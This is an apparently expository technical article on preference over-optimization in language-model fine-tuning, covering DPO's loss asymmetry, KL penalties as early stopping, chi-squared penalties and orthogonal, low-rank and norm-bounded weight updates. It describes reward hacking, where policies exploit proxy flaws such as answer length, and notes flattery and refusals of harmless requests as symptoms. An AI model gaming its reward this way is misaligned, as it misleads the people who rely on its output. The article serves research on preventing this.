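# Restricting weight updates to prevent preference over-optimization: orthogonal, low-rank, norm-bounded and trust-region methods

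## Over-optimized preferences and restricted weight updates

Preference optimization adjusts a pretrained language model so that its answers agree better with human judgement. A person, or a model used in place of one, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones picked. The score that training maximizes is only a proxy for quality, and past some point the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this well-known failure over-optimization.

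Many remedies for preference over-optimization change the data, the score or the training loss. Others restrict changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights may only rotate, change in a few directions, change by a limited amount, or change in steps that keep the model's behaviour close to a reference. Researchers hope that, under any of these four restrictions, a model that stays near its pretrained state will have less room to exploit flaws in the score. Experiments are needed to determine whether it exploits them less or just takes longer to do so.

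### From comparisons to a reward

A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions. Preference training usually starts from a model that developers have already trained on good example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A frozen copy of that starting model serves as the *reference model*, π_ref.

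Each item of preference data consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w (w for winner) and a rejected answer y_l (l for loser). To turn such choices into numbers, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden score r(x, y) and the chance of winning depends on the gap between two scores:

P(y_1 beats y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, because only differences matter. A *reward model* is a network that estimates these scores. Developers usually build it from a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and they fit it by minimizing −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the data.

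Reinforcement learning then samples answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

maximize E(r(x, y)) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E is the average over prompts and the policy's answers, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. D_KL is the *KL divergence*, the average over the policy's answers of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models behave identically. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For example, a policy that always gives one answer, to which the reference model assigned probability 0.2, is 1.6 nats from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among answers on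 which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

The reward model's score is a *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the quality that people want, which experimenters estimate with a stronger reward model, human raters or a test without loopholes. Over-optimization begins when the proxy reward keeps rising but the true reward does not. A model is *reward hacking* when it earns proxy reward through a flaw in the reward instead of by doing the task. Lambert separates over-optimization from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimized model may score well on the proxy for both, but the proxy was the wrong thing to measure.

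Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term in Z(x) cancels. Putting the trainable policy π in place of π* yields the DPO loss:

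L = −E( log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ).

The average is now over the stored preference pairs, and β has the same role as before. β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is an implicit reward. The expression inside σ is the *margin*, which is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. In DPO, this margin is the proxy that training increases.

### How the DPO loss goes wrong

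Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and rejected answers a probability of 0.2 each. Raising the chosen answer's probability to 1 would add log(1/0.2) = 1.6 to its log-probability, which is the maximum possible gain. But lowering the rejected answer's probability can increase the log-ratio between the two answers without limit. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.001 adds 5.3 to the log-ratio, and lowering it from 0.2 to one in a million adds 12.2.

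Comparing two policies under the same loss, with β = 0.1, shows the consequence. Policy A raises the probability of the chosen answer to 0.8 and lowers that of the rejected one to 0.1, which is the intended result. Its loss is 0.59. Policy B halves the chosen probability to 0.1 and lowers the rejected one to one in a million. Its loss is only 0.27, so minimizing the DPO loss favors policy B, even though it also raises the total probability of answers that nobody compared from 0.6 to almost 0.9. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) plots the same loss as a contour map and finds that it is lowest wherever the rejected probability is near zero, regardless of the chosen probability. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses this asymmetry to argue for rotating weights.

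The ceiling at 1 cannot fully explain this, because real answers run to many tokens (the word pieces that a model emits one by one), and a whole answer typically starts with a probability far below 0.2, so it has plenty of room to rise. The softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into token probabilities, explains part of the rest. Raising the raw score of a token with probability p by a small amount raises its log-probability by only (1 − p) times that amount, which is a twentieth of it at p = 0.95 and nearly all of it at p = 0.01. It is therefore harder to raise the log-probability of a likely token than to lower that of an unlikely one. The loss gradient shrinks as the margin grows, but this limits the updates only weakly, since at policy B the gradient still has almost half of its initial weight.

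Measurements are consistent with this arithmetic. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on a public set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-probability of rejected answers fell by 26.35, as intended, but that of chosen answers also fell by 11.90, making them about 150,000 times less likely. Unrelated answers fell by 27.55. The probability had moved to the outputs that were already most likely. Weakening the push on rejected answers that were already improbable reduced the margin between chosen and rejected answers from 14.45 to 8.48, but chosen answers rose by 1.17 and unrelated ones barely fell, so a large margin is poor evidence of healthy training.

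Researchers disagree about why the chosen answer becomes less likely and how much this matters. *Gradient-Gated DPO* attributes the drop to a "squeezing effect", in which pushing one answer's probability down concentrates probability on the answer that is already most likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) proves that the chosen answer never becomes less likely in the simple linear setting where researchers first described squeezing. It argues instead that the network often represents the chosen and rejected answers similarly, so pushing one down also lowers the other. A drop in the chosen answer's probability need not mean a worse model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) note that SFT has usually already trained the reference model on the chosen answers, so almost any movement away from that model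 makes them less likely. In their experiments, quality first improved as those probabilities fell, then declined.

That rise and fall is characteristic of over-optimization. The same experiments trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. As KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell for DPO and two related losses, although the largest model showed little or no decline under one of them, IPO, which targets a fixed margin. With a weak KL constraint, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

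The visible symptoms of over-optimization are long answers, repetition and forgetting. Yang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's answers on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, were 70% longer on average after DPO than after SFT, and some were largely meaningless repetition. Length is easy to over-optimize because human and AI raters tend to favour longer answers, and training amplifies this tendency. Lambert also lists milder symptoms in early chat models, such as stock phrases, constant hedging, flattery and refusals of harmless requests.

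Forgetting, which practitioners also call the alignment tax, can be very uneven across tasks. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model eight times using a form of DPO with an added term that keeps the likelihood of chosen answers from falling. At least 96% of the margin between chosen and rejected answers came from suppressing the rejected ones. Accuracy dropped by 0.55 points at extracting three fields from a financial filing, 3.52 points at writing tool calls, and 30 points at sorting queries under five labels. The preference data covered neither extraction nor sorting, so missing coverage alone does not explain why sorting suffered so much more. Yuan ran no version without the added term and does not attribute the damage to the suppression. The experiment does show that damage on this scale can occur when training updates only 0.034% of the parameters,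 here through low-rank updates of the kind defined below.

### One layer and four restrictions

Much of a language model's computation consists of multiplying vectors by matrices. A layer that does this has a pretrained matrix W0 with d rows and n columns, and each column is called a *neuron*. For an input vector x, the layer outputs W0ᵀx, so each output number is the inner product of one neuron with x. A neuron's direction determines which inputs produce a large output, and its length scales that output.

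Feed the layer every input of length 1, and the outputs trace out an ellipsoid. The lengths of its half-axes are the *singular values* of the matrix, σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …, and the whole list is its *spectrum*. Three summaries of the spectrum recur throughout the literature:

- The *rank* is the number of singular values that are not zero, that is, the number of independent directions in which the matrix acts.
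- The *spectral norm* ‖W‖₂ is the largest singular value, the most that the matrix can stretch any input.
- The *Frobenius norm* ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

A matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank 2, spectral norm 3 and Frobenius norm √10, or about 3.16.

Training replaces W0 by W. The *update* is the difference, Δ = W − W0, and it has singular values, a rank and norms of its own. In this notation the four families are:

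| Family | Restriction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | W = R·W0, with RᵀR = I | All neurons of the layer turn or reflect together |
| Low-rank | Δ = BA, so rank(Δ) ≤ r | The layer changes in at most r directions |
| Norm-bounded | ‖Δ‖ ≤ δ | The layer changes by a limited amount |
| Trust region | D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ κ | The policy's answers stay near the reference model's |

I is the identity matrix, and R is a square matrix that preserves all lengths and angles. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. This is the form of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes W0 and trains only A and B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer with r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The developer chooses the bounds δ and κ. The KL penalty is a softer alternative to the trust region that penalizes distance instead of setting a fixed limit.

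These restrictions constrain different things. Rotating the small diagonal matrix above by 90 degrees leaves its singular values at 3 and 1, but the update has a spectral norm of 4.2, larger than the matrix's own norm of 3. A rank-1 update can have any norm, and an update with a tiny norm can still have full rank and change every angle a little. Some methods therefore combine restrictions. *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2025) treats rank and norm as separate measures of an update's size and limits both. The method in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) caps the singular values of a low-rank update at a level taken from the pretrained layer's singular values.

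### Preserving weights and preserving behaviour

Advocates of all four families say that their methods preserve what the model learned in pretraining, but they mean two different things. Orthogonal, low-rank and norm-bounded methods preserve some property of the weights, such as the angles between neurons or closeness to W0, and linear algebra determines exactly what each one guarantees. Trust-region methods preserve the model's behaviour, meaning the probabilities it assigns to answers, without restricting the weights themselves.

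The argument for looking at weights assumes that particular features of a weight matrix carry its knowledge. In *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that angles between neurons capture what matters better than plain distance from the pretrained weights does. In a toy test, they trained a network to reproduce pictures of flowers and then ran it using only the angles between neurons and inputs. It reproduced the pictures almost perfectly, whereas using only magnitudes gave nothing usable. This result is suggestive, but a small image network is very different from a language model trained on preferences.

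The best evidence for measuring changes in behaviour rather than in weights comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it on a digit task alone, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting between runs, while measures of weight change, including the spectral norm of the update, accounted for 34% to 58%. The 96% figure averages KL divergence over the original model's outputs. Averaging over the new model's outputs, as the usual penalty does, gave 93%. When they trained the network with supervision on labels constructed to minimize KL divergence, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

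The result is weaker in larger models. In language models with 3 billion parameters, Shenfeld and colleagues' curve accounted for 71% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) separately compared several models and datasets and found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, and a larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting. *RL's Razor* also did not test the angles between neurons, which the orthogonal methods depend on. The evidence therefore counts against simple weight distance as a measure of what a model retains, but it does not show whether structural measures work better.

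Both studies also concern forgetting, which is only one symptom of over-optimization. A policy can keep all its old skills and still pad its answers to raise its score from a reward model. Keeping the policy close to the reference model may even encourage cruder exploits. In the 2024 summarization experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that the implicit reward tracked answer length more closely under tight KL budgets than under loose ones. They hypothesize that a policy that can change only a little will use that change to exploit the simplest feature that raises its reward.

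### Limits on each step and limits on total distance

The restrictions in the table compare the current model with a fixed starting point. Training proceeds in many small steps, however, and some methods limit only the step. Let W_t be the matrix after t steps, and suppose that no step exceeds ε in norm. By the triangle inequality,

‖W_T − W0‖ ≤ ‖W_1 − W0‖ + ‖W_2 − W_1‖ + … + ‖W_T − W_(T−1)‖ ≤ Tε,

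and the two ends are equal when every step has full length and points the same way. Steps of 0.001 can carry a layer a distance of 2 in 2,000 updates. Steps in unrelated random directions would mostly cancel, and the typical distance would grow only with the square root of T, to about 0.045. A flaw in a reward is not random, though. If longer answers score higher in every batch, every batch pushes in a similar direction, and the run drifts towards the Tε case.

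The gap between a single step and the total is even wider in KL divergence, which grows with the square of small displacements. Shifting a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 by a distance m produces a KL divergence of m²/2. A single shift of 0.1 therefore produces 0.005 nats, while a hundred such shifts in the same direction produce 50 nats, ten thousand times as much. This is one reason researchers often plot results against the square root of KL divergence, which behaves more like a distance.

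Whether a method limits each training step or the total change does not depend only on which of the four families it belongs to. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, clips each update and so limits the step. A KL penalty against a frozen reference model limits the total change, but if the developer replaces the reference model during training, the penalty limits only the change within each stage. LoRA holds the whole update to rank r, but a developer who merges the update into the weights and starts a fresh one can reach rank 2r after two rounds and kr after k. Repeated rotations always satisfy the orthogonal restriction, because one rotation followed by another is also a rotation, but the restriction alone does not limit how far a layer can turn.

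Limiting the size of each step therefore cannot rule out over-optimization in a long enough run. Limiting the total distance from the starting model can, but only if no damaging exploit lies within that limit. To tell whether a method reduces over-optimization or only delays it, experimenters have to compare true reward at equal distance from the starting model. This comparison has been used longest in work on the KL penalty.

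## The KL penalty: does it reduce over-optimization or delay it?

Comparing true reward at equal distance from the starting model requires many measurements of true reward, and human ratings are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by treating a large reward model's score as the true reward. This let them track true reward throughout training and see how a KL penalty affected it.

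### A reward model in place of people

This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy. They set the starting policy's average gold score to 0 and measured gains in standard deviations.

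They optimized in two ways. PPO changed the policy's weights. Best-of-n sampling left the weights alone, drew n answers from the policy and kept the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fit the gold score R:

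- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)
- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are fitted numbers, and this β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Roughly, α is the gain per unit of distance and β is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot hold at the very start of training.

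In reinforcement learning, the same α fit every proxy size, but β fell steadily as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked higher with larger proxies. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a smaller one because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

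### The penalty as early stopping

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. Gao and colleagues varied its strength in a separate experiment, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty, and levelled off when the penalty was strong. However, the gold score depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. Penalized runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence as the others but ended at an earlier point on it, which the paper calls "akin to early stopping".

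At a given KL divergence, penalized policies earned a higher proxy score than unpenalized ones, but their gold score was not measurably better. The penalty therefore widened the gap between the two scores, which a defence against reward hacking should narrow. PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimization than the explicit penalty, and Gao and colleagues could not explain why.

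*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* finds that the KL penalty acts like early stopping, but warns that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. The experiments mostly used PPO's default settings. The evidence is also visual, and in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether the equivalence had been quantified, because it is hard to judge by eye from the plots.

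Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) write in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that KL penalties significantly reduce reward hacking but restrict the policy so much that its performance suffers. This is consistent with the penalty acting like early stopping, which would avoid later damage but also miss any later gains. They propose instead penalizing an answer's distance from the SFT model's answers in the reward model's internal representation. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that reward-hacked answers were outliers in that representation.

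### Telling delay from reduction

A worked example shows how easy it is to confuse reducing over-optimization with delaying it in an experiment. Take the reinforcement learning formula with α = 1 and β = 0.3. The slope of R is α − β − β ln d, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), or about 10.3, a KL divergence of about 106 nats. The true reward R peaks there at βd, or about 3.1. It falls back to zero at about d = 28, and beyond that the policy is worse than the model it started from.

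The table shows four hypothetical runs in which d grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it roughly did in the unpenalized runs. In the first run, d grows by 0.01 per step, and in the second by 0.005. The third matches the first until d reaches 5 and stops growing, as it might under a strong KL penalty. In the fourth, d also grows by 0.01 per step, but a better reward model lowers β to 0.25.

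| Run | True reward at step 1,000 | At step 2,000 | At step 4,000 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 3.1 | 2.0 | −4.3 | 3.1 |
| Half speed | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Halted at d = 5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Better reward model | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 5.0 |

Half-speed training follows the same curve as normal training but takes twice as many steps. It reaches the same peak about a thousand steps later, and by step 4,000 it has lost as much as the normal run had by step 2,000. Comparing the runs only at step 2,000 would therefore give the slower one a misleading advantage of 1.1. A lower learning rate would produce this apparent advantage, and so might any restriction on the weights that slows the policy down.

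Four measurements show whether a method reduces over-optimization or delays it: true reward against training steps, true reward against KL divergence, peak true reward, and true reward after long training. A method *delays* over-optimization if its true reward peaks at a later step than in an ordinary run, but follows the same curve against KL divergence, reaches the same peak and still falls in a long run. It *reduces* over-optimization if it either reaches a higher peak or keeps a higher true reward at KL divergences where the ordinary run is already declining, and if that advantage lasts through long training.

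A method that stops the policy from changing, as the KL penalty did for Gao and colleagues, preserves true reward over a long run without raising its peak. This is useful, but a developer who can measure true reward well enough to pick the right checkpoint could get the same result by keeping an earlier one. If the proxy reward has also stopped rising, a stable true reward may only mean that training has stalled.

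Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods, because best-of-n reached its peak at a far smaller divergence than reinforcement learning did. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting the proxy or the true reward, while small, well-aimed changes can alter behaviour a great deal. A restricted method might therefore look better at equal KL divergence simply because it makes fewer irrelevant changes. The peak true reward does not depend on the distance measure, so it is more reliable evidence when it disagrees with a comparison at equal KL divergence. Another check is to plot true reward against proxy reward. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike on that plot, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher true reward.

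### The same hump without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the rise and fall of win rates in their DPO experiments. The formula's error was half that of a parabola in KL divergence. But a parabola in d fit about as well, so the data support the rise and fall without specifically supporting the formula's logarithmic term. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, reached much higher KL divergences than the larger ones under the same penalty strengths, and its win rate began to decline almost at once. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained on dialogue preferences also showed over-optimization.

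Their explanation is that preference pairs leave most of the policy undetermined. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, where one rater preferred the first to the second, another preferred the second to the first, and nobody rated the third. If the reference model gives the first two answers equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. A policy that gives them 50% each has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and the unrated answer 98%. Real datasets cover a tiny share of possible answers, so training can easily shift probability towards answers that nobody has judged.

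A developer cannot use the training statistics to choose the checkpoint with the highest win rate, because within each model size, neither the DPO loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs was clearly related to win rate. Correcting for answer length changed the win-rate curve but did not remove the decline. Early stopping may explain part of IPO's smaller decline, because the IPO loss tended to keep the policy at lower KL divergences for the same penalty strength.

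### Which errors a KL limit can contain

Whether a KL limit contains the damage from a flawed reward depends on how often extreme errors occur. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show that if the rewards of the reference model's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy within K nats of that model can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). This bound is the minimum over t of K/t + tσ²/2, which limits the gain for every positive t. A budget of 8 nats therefore allows a gain of at most four standard deviations. The square-root growth also matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where true reward grows roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence.

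In the same model, the amount of preference data sets a second ceiling. With M comparisons, the gain in true reward cannot exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only 37%. The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, since a larger budget adds risk without adding usable information.

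Aouad and colleagues checked the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a linear fit in √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 99.0% for a fit in ln M and 57% for a fit in M. They used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates an ideal KL-penalized policy. They did not train policies, so they could not test whether a penalty during training acts like early stopping.

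Their data ceiling applies to every way of using the comparisons, but the proof assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another. Language models do generalize from the answers in the comparisons to other answers, so a weight restriction that improves this generalization could still raise the peak.

The bound σ√(2K) fails when extreme scores are more common than under a normal distribution. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, policies can achieve arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

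For example, suppose the reference model scores above t with probability 1/t³, so it scores above 1,000 once in a billion answers. A policy that scores above 1,000 in 1% of its answers, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises the average score by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the threshold to 100,000 and lowering the frequency to one in 10,000 gives the same gain with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. If those scores come from errors in the proxy, true reward barely changes. With a light tail such as e^(−t), a gain of 10 requires about 10 nats, however high the threshold.

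The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The larger one, Starling 7B, gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 answers from a Llama model, but its scores on random token strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 in reward. Large reward gains at a very small KL divergence therefore look unlikely for these reward models, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. Other rewards, such as trading profits, are known to be heavy-tailed.

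Light tails do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true reward is unbounded and the proxy adds an independent, light-tailed error, then weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit. Gao and colleagues instead found that true reward rose and then fell, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on the true reward. For example, a proxy might be accurate for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones. Even if its errors averaged zero at every level of quality, its highest scores would go mainly to mediocre answers that it happened to overrate. Gao and colleagues suggest a similar cause, that a feature such as length indicates quality in the reward model's training data but not outside it.

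### Penalizing the probability ratio

KL divergence gives only a small penalty for making rare answers much more likely, because it counts the logarithm of the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 1% multiplies it by 10,000 but adds only 0.09 to the KL sum. The same change adds 100 to the average of the ratio itself. Up to constants, that average is the *chi-squared divergence*, and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) builds a preference method, χPO, on it. χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the ratio in the loss with the ratio plus its logarithm.

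The mixed penalty in χPO sharply limits how much the optimal policy can boost any single answer. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, an optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β can multiply an answer's probability by up to about exp(R_max/β). Under the mixed penalty, the limit is about 1 + R_max/β. For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that has four possible answers. The reference model gives probability 1/2 to a safe answer with true reward 0.5, 1/(2n) to each of two rare answers, where n is the number of comparisons, and the rest to a fourth answer with reward 0. One rare answer has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but the data may well contain neither, so the reward model can easily confuse them. If it does, then with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05 the KL-penalized policy puts 96% of its probability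 on the rare answer with reward 0. Its average true reward is 0.02, far below the reference model's 0.25. The χPO policy puts 0.5% on that answer and has an average true reward of 0.497. Choosing the best β for the KL penalty would raise the KL-penalized policy's reward to 0.47, but Huang and colleagues show that the remaining shortfall shrinks exponentially more slowly for DPO than for χPO as the data grow.

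They also prove a general guarantee for χPO, assuming that the policy class can represent the ideal penalized policy and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. With a suitable β, χPO's shortfall against any other policy π* shrinks like √(C/n), where C is the average of π*/π_ref over the answers of π*. The trained policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy whose answers the reference model produces reasonably often. DPO has no such guarantee, because its bound depends on the policy that the data cover worst.

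Huang and colleagues tested the theory on a small scale by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the final summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs.

| Penalty strength β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
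| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At β = 0.05, the usual setting for DPO, the best win rates of DPO and χPO differ by less than their standard errors. DPO's true peak may be higher than the table shows, because when Huang and colleagues tracked its win rate during training, it peaked about halfway through the first pass. χPO's win rate declined later and less, but it had still fallen by more than eight points after four passes. χPO also stayed much closer to the reference model in KL divergence at the same β. It would produce this pattern if it moved more slowly than DPO along a similar curve of win rate against KL divergence. Huang and colleagues plot the two quantities separately against training steps, so their results do not show which method is better at equal divergence.

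The contrast is much larger at β = 0.005, where DPO collapsed while χPO stayed between 50% and 53% through all four passes. A developer who sets the penalty too low or trains too long therefore loses far less with χPO. However, χPO's best result at β = 0.005 was three points below DPO's result after one pass at the usual setting, so there is evidence that χPO reduces the damage from over-optimization but not that it improves peak performance.

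## What each restriction provably keeps

Orthogonal, low-rank and norm-bounded methods, unlike a KL penalty, come with theorems about what training cannot change inside a layer. The earlier example, W0 = diag(3, 1), has two inputs and two outputs, which is enough to test what those theorems allow. Its neurons' weight vectors have lengths 3 and 1 and are perpendicular. The input (1, 0) produces the output (3, 0), and the input (0, 1) produces (0, 1).

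The table shows the effects of five updates on this layer. Its last column gives the largest distance the output can move for an input of length 1, which equals the spectral norm of the update Δ. Hyperspherical energy, defined below, measures how crowded the neurons' directions are.

| Update to diag(3, 1) | Singular values | Angle between neurons | Hyperspherical energy | Largest output change |
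|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn both neurons by 90° | 3 and 1 | 90° | 1.41 | 4.2 |
| Turn both neurons by 180° (R = −I) | 3 and 1 | 90° | 1.41 | 6 |
| Turn the outputs by 45° | 3 and 1 | 143° | 1.05 | 2.3 |
| Lengthen the second neuron by 100 (rank 1) | 101 and 3 | 90° | 1.41 | 100 |
| Any update of spectral norm 0.1 or less | 2.9 to 3.1 and 0.9 to 1.1 | 82° to 98° | 1.3 to 1.5 | 0.1 |

### Rotations keep lengths and angles

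For an orthogonal update W = RW0, one line of algebra gives the whole guarantee:

WᵀW = W0ᵀRᵀRW0 = W0ᵀW0.

Multiplying W by an orthogonal matrix R leaves WᵀW unchanged. The diagonal of WᵀW holds the squared length of each neuron and the other entries the inner products between neurons, so every length and angle stays the same. So do the singular values, because the nonzero ones are the square roots of the nonzero eigenvalues of WᵀW. Conversely, if two matrices of the same shape have the same WᵀW, some orthogonal R turns one into the other. This is a classical result, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove again in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. An orthogonal method therefore preserves only the lengths and angles of a layer's neurons and whatever follows from them.

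Hyperspherical energy condenses the angles into one number. Writing ŵ_i = w_i/‖w_i‖ for the direction of neuron i,

HE(W) = Σ_{i≠j} 1/‖ŵ_i − ŵ_j‖.

In W0 the two directions are √2 apart and the sum counts the pair twice, so the energy is 2/√2, or about 1.41. If the angle between them narrowed to 10 degrees, the energy would rise to about 11.5. *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which applies rotations to DPO, traces the idea to the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find the arrangement of charges on a sphere that minimizes their energy. *Orthogonal Over-Parameterized Training* (2020), which uses rotations to train networks from scratch, states that the energy is lowest when the neurons' directions spread evenly over the sphere. In fine-tuning, Qiu and colleagues aim to keep the pretrained energy rather than lower it, because spreading the neurons evenly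 could destroy what the model has learned.

An update can keep the energy without keeping the singular values, and vice versa. Making the first neuron of W0 ten times longer leaves the energy at 1.41 but raises the largest singular value from 3 to 30. Turning the outputs by 45 degrees, W = W0P, keeps the singular values at 3 and 1 but changes the energy, because it widens the angle between the neurons to 143 degrees. This matters for methods that rotate on both sides, W = RW0P. *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation* (Qiu, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for pretraining because it gives a layer more freedom than a one-sided rotation. The paper cites a theorem that, for non-square matrices, two-sided rotation is the only kind of linear map that always keeps the largest singular value. *HOFT* (Moreno Arcas, Sanchis and colleagues, 2025) uses the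 same form for fine-tuning and assumes that keeping the singular values also keeps the energy, which the 45-degree example disproves.

The guarantee does not cover the layer's output. Since Wᵀx = W0ᵀ(Rᵀx), the rotated layer gives x the output that the pretrained layer would have given Rᵀx, which may be very different from x. After the quarter turn, the output for the input (−1, 1)/√2 changes from (−2.1, 0.7) to (2.1, 0.7), a move of 4.2. With R = −I, every output changes sign. In the last layer of a language model, that would make the least likely next token the most likely, even though every length, angle and singular value is preserved.

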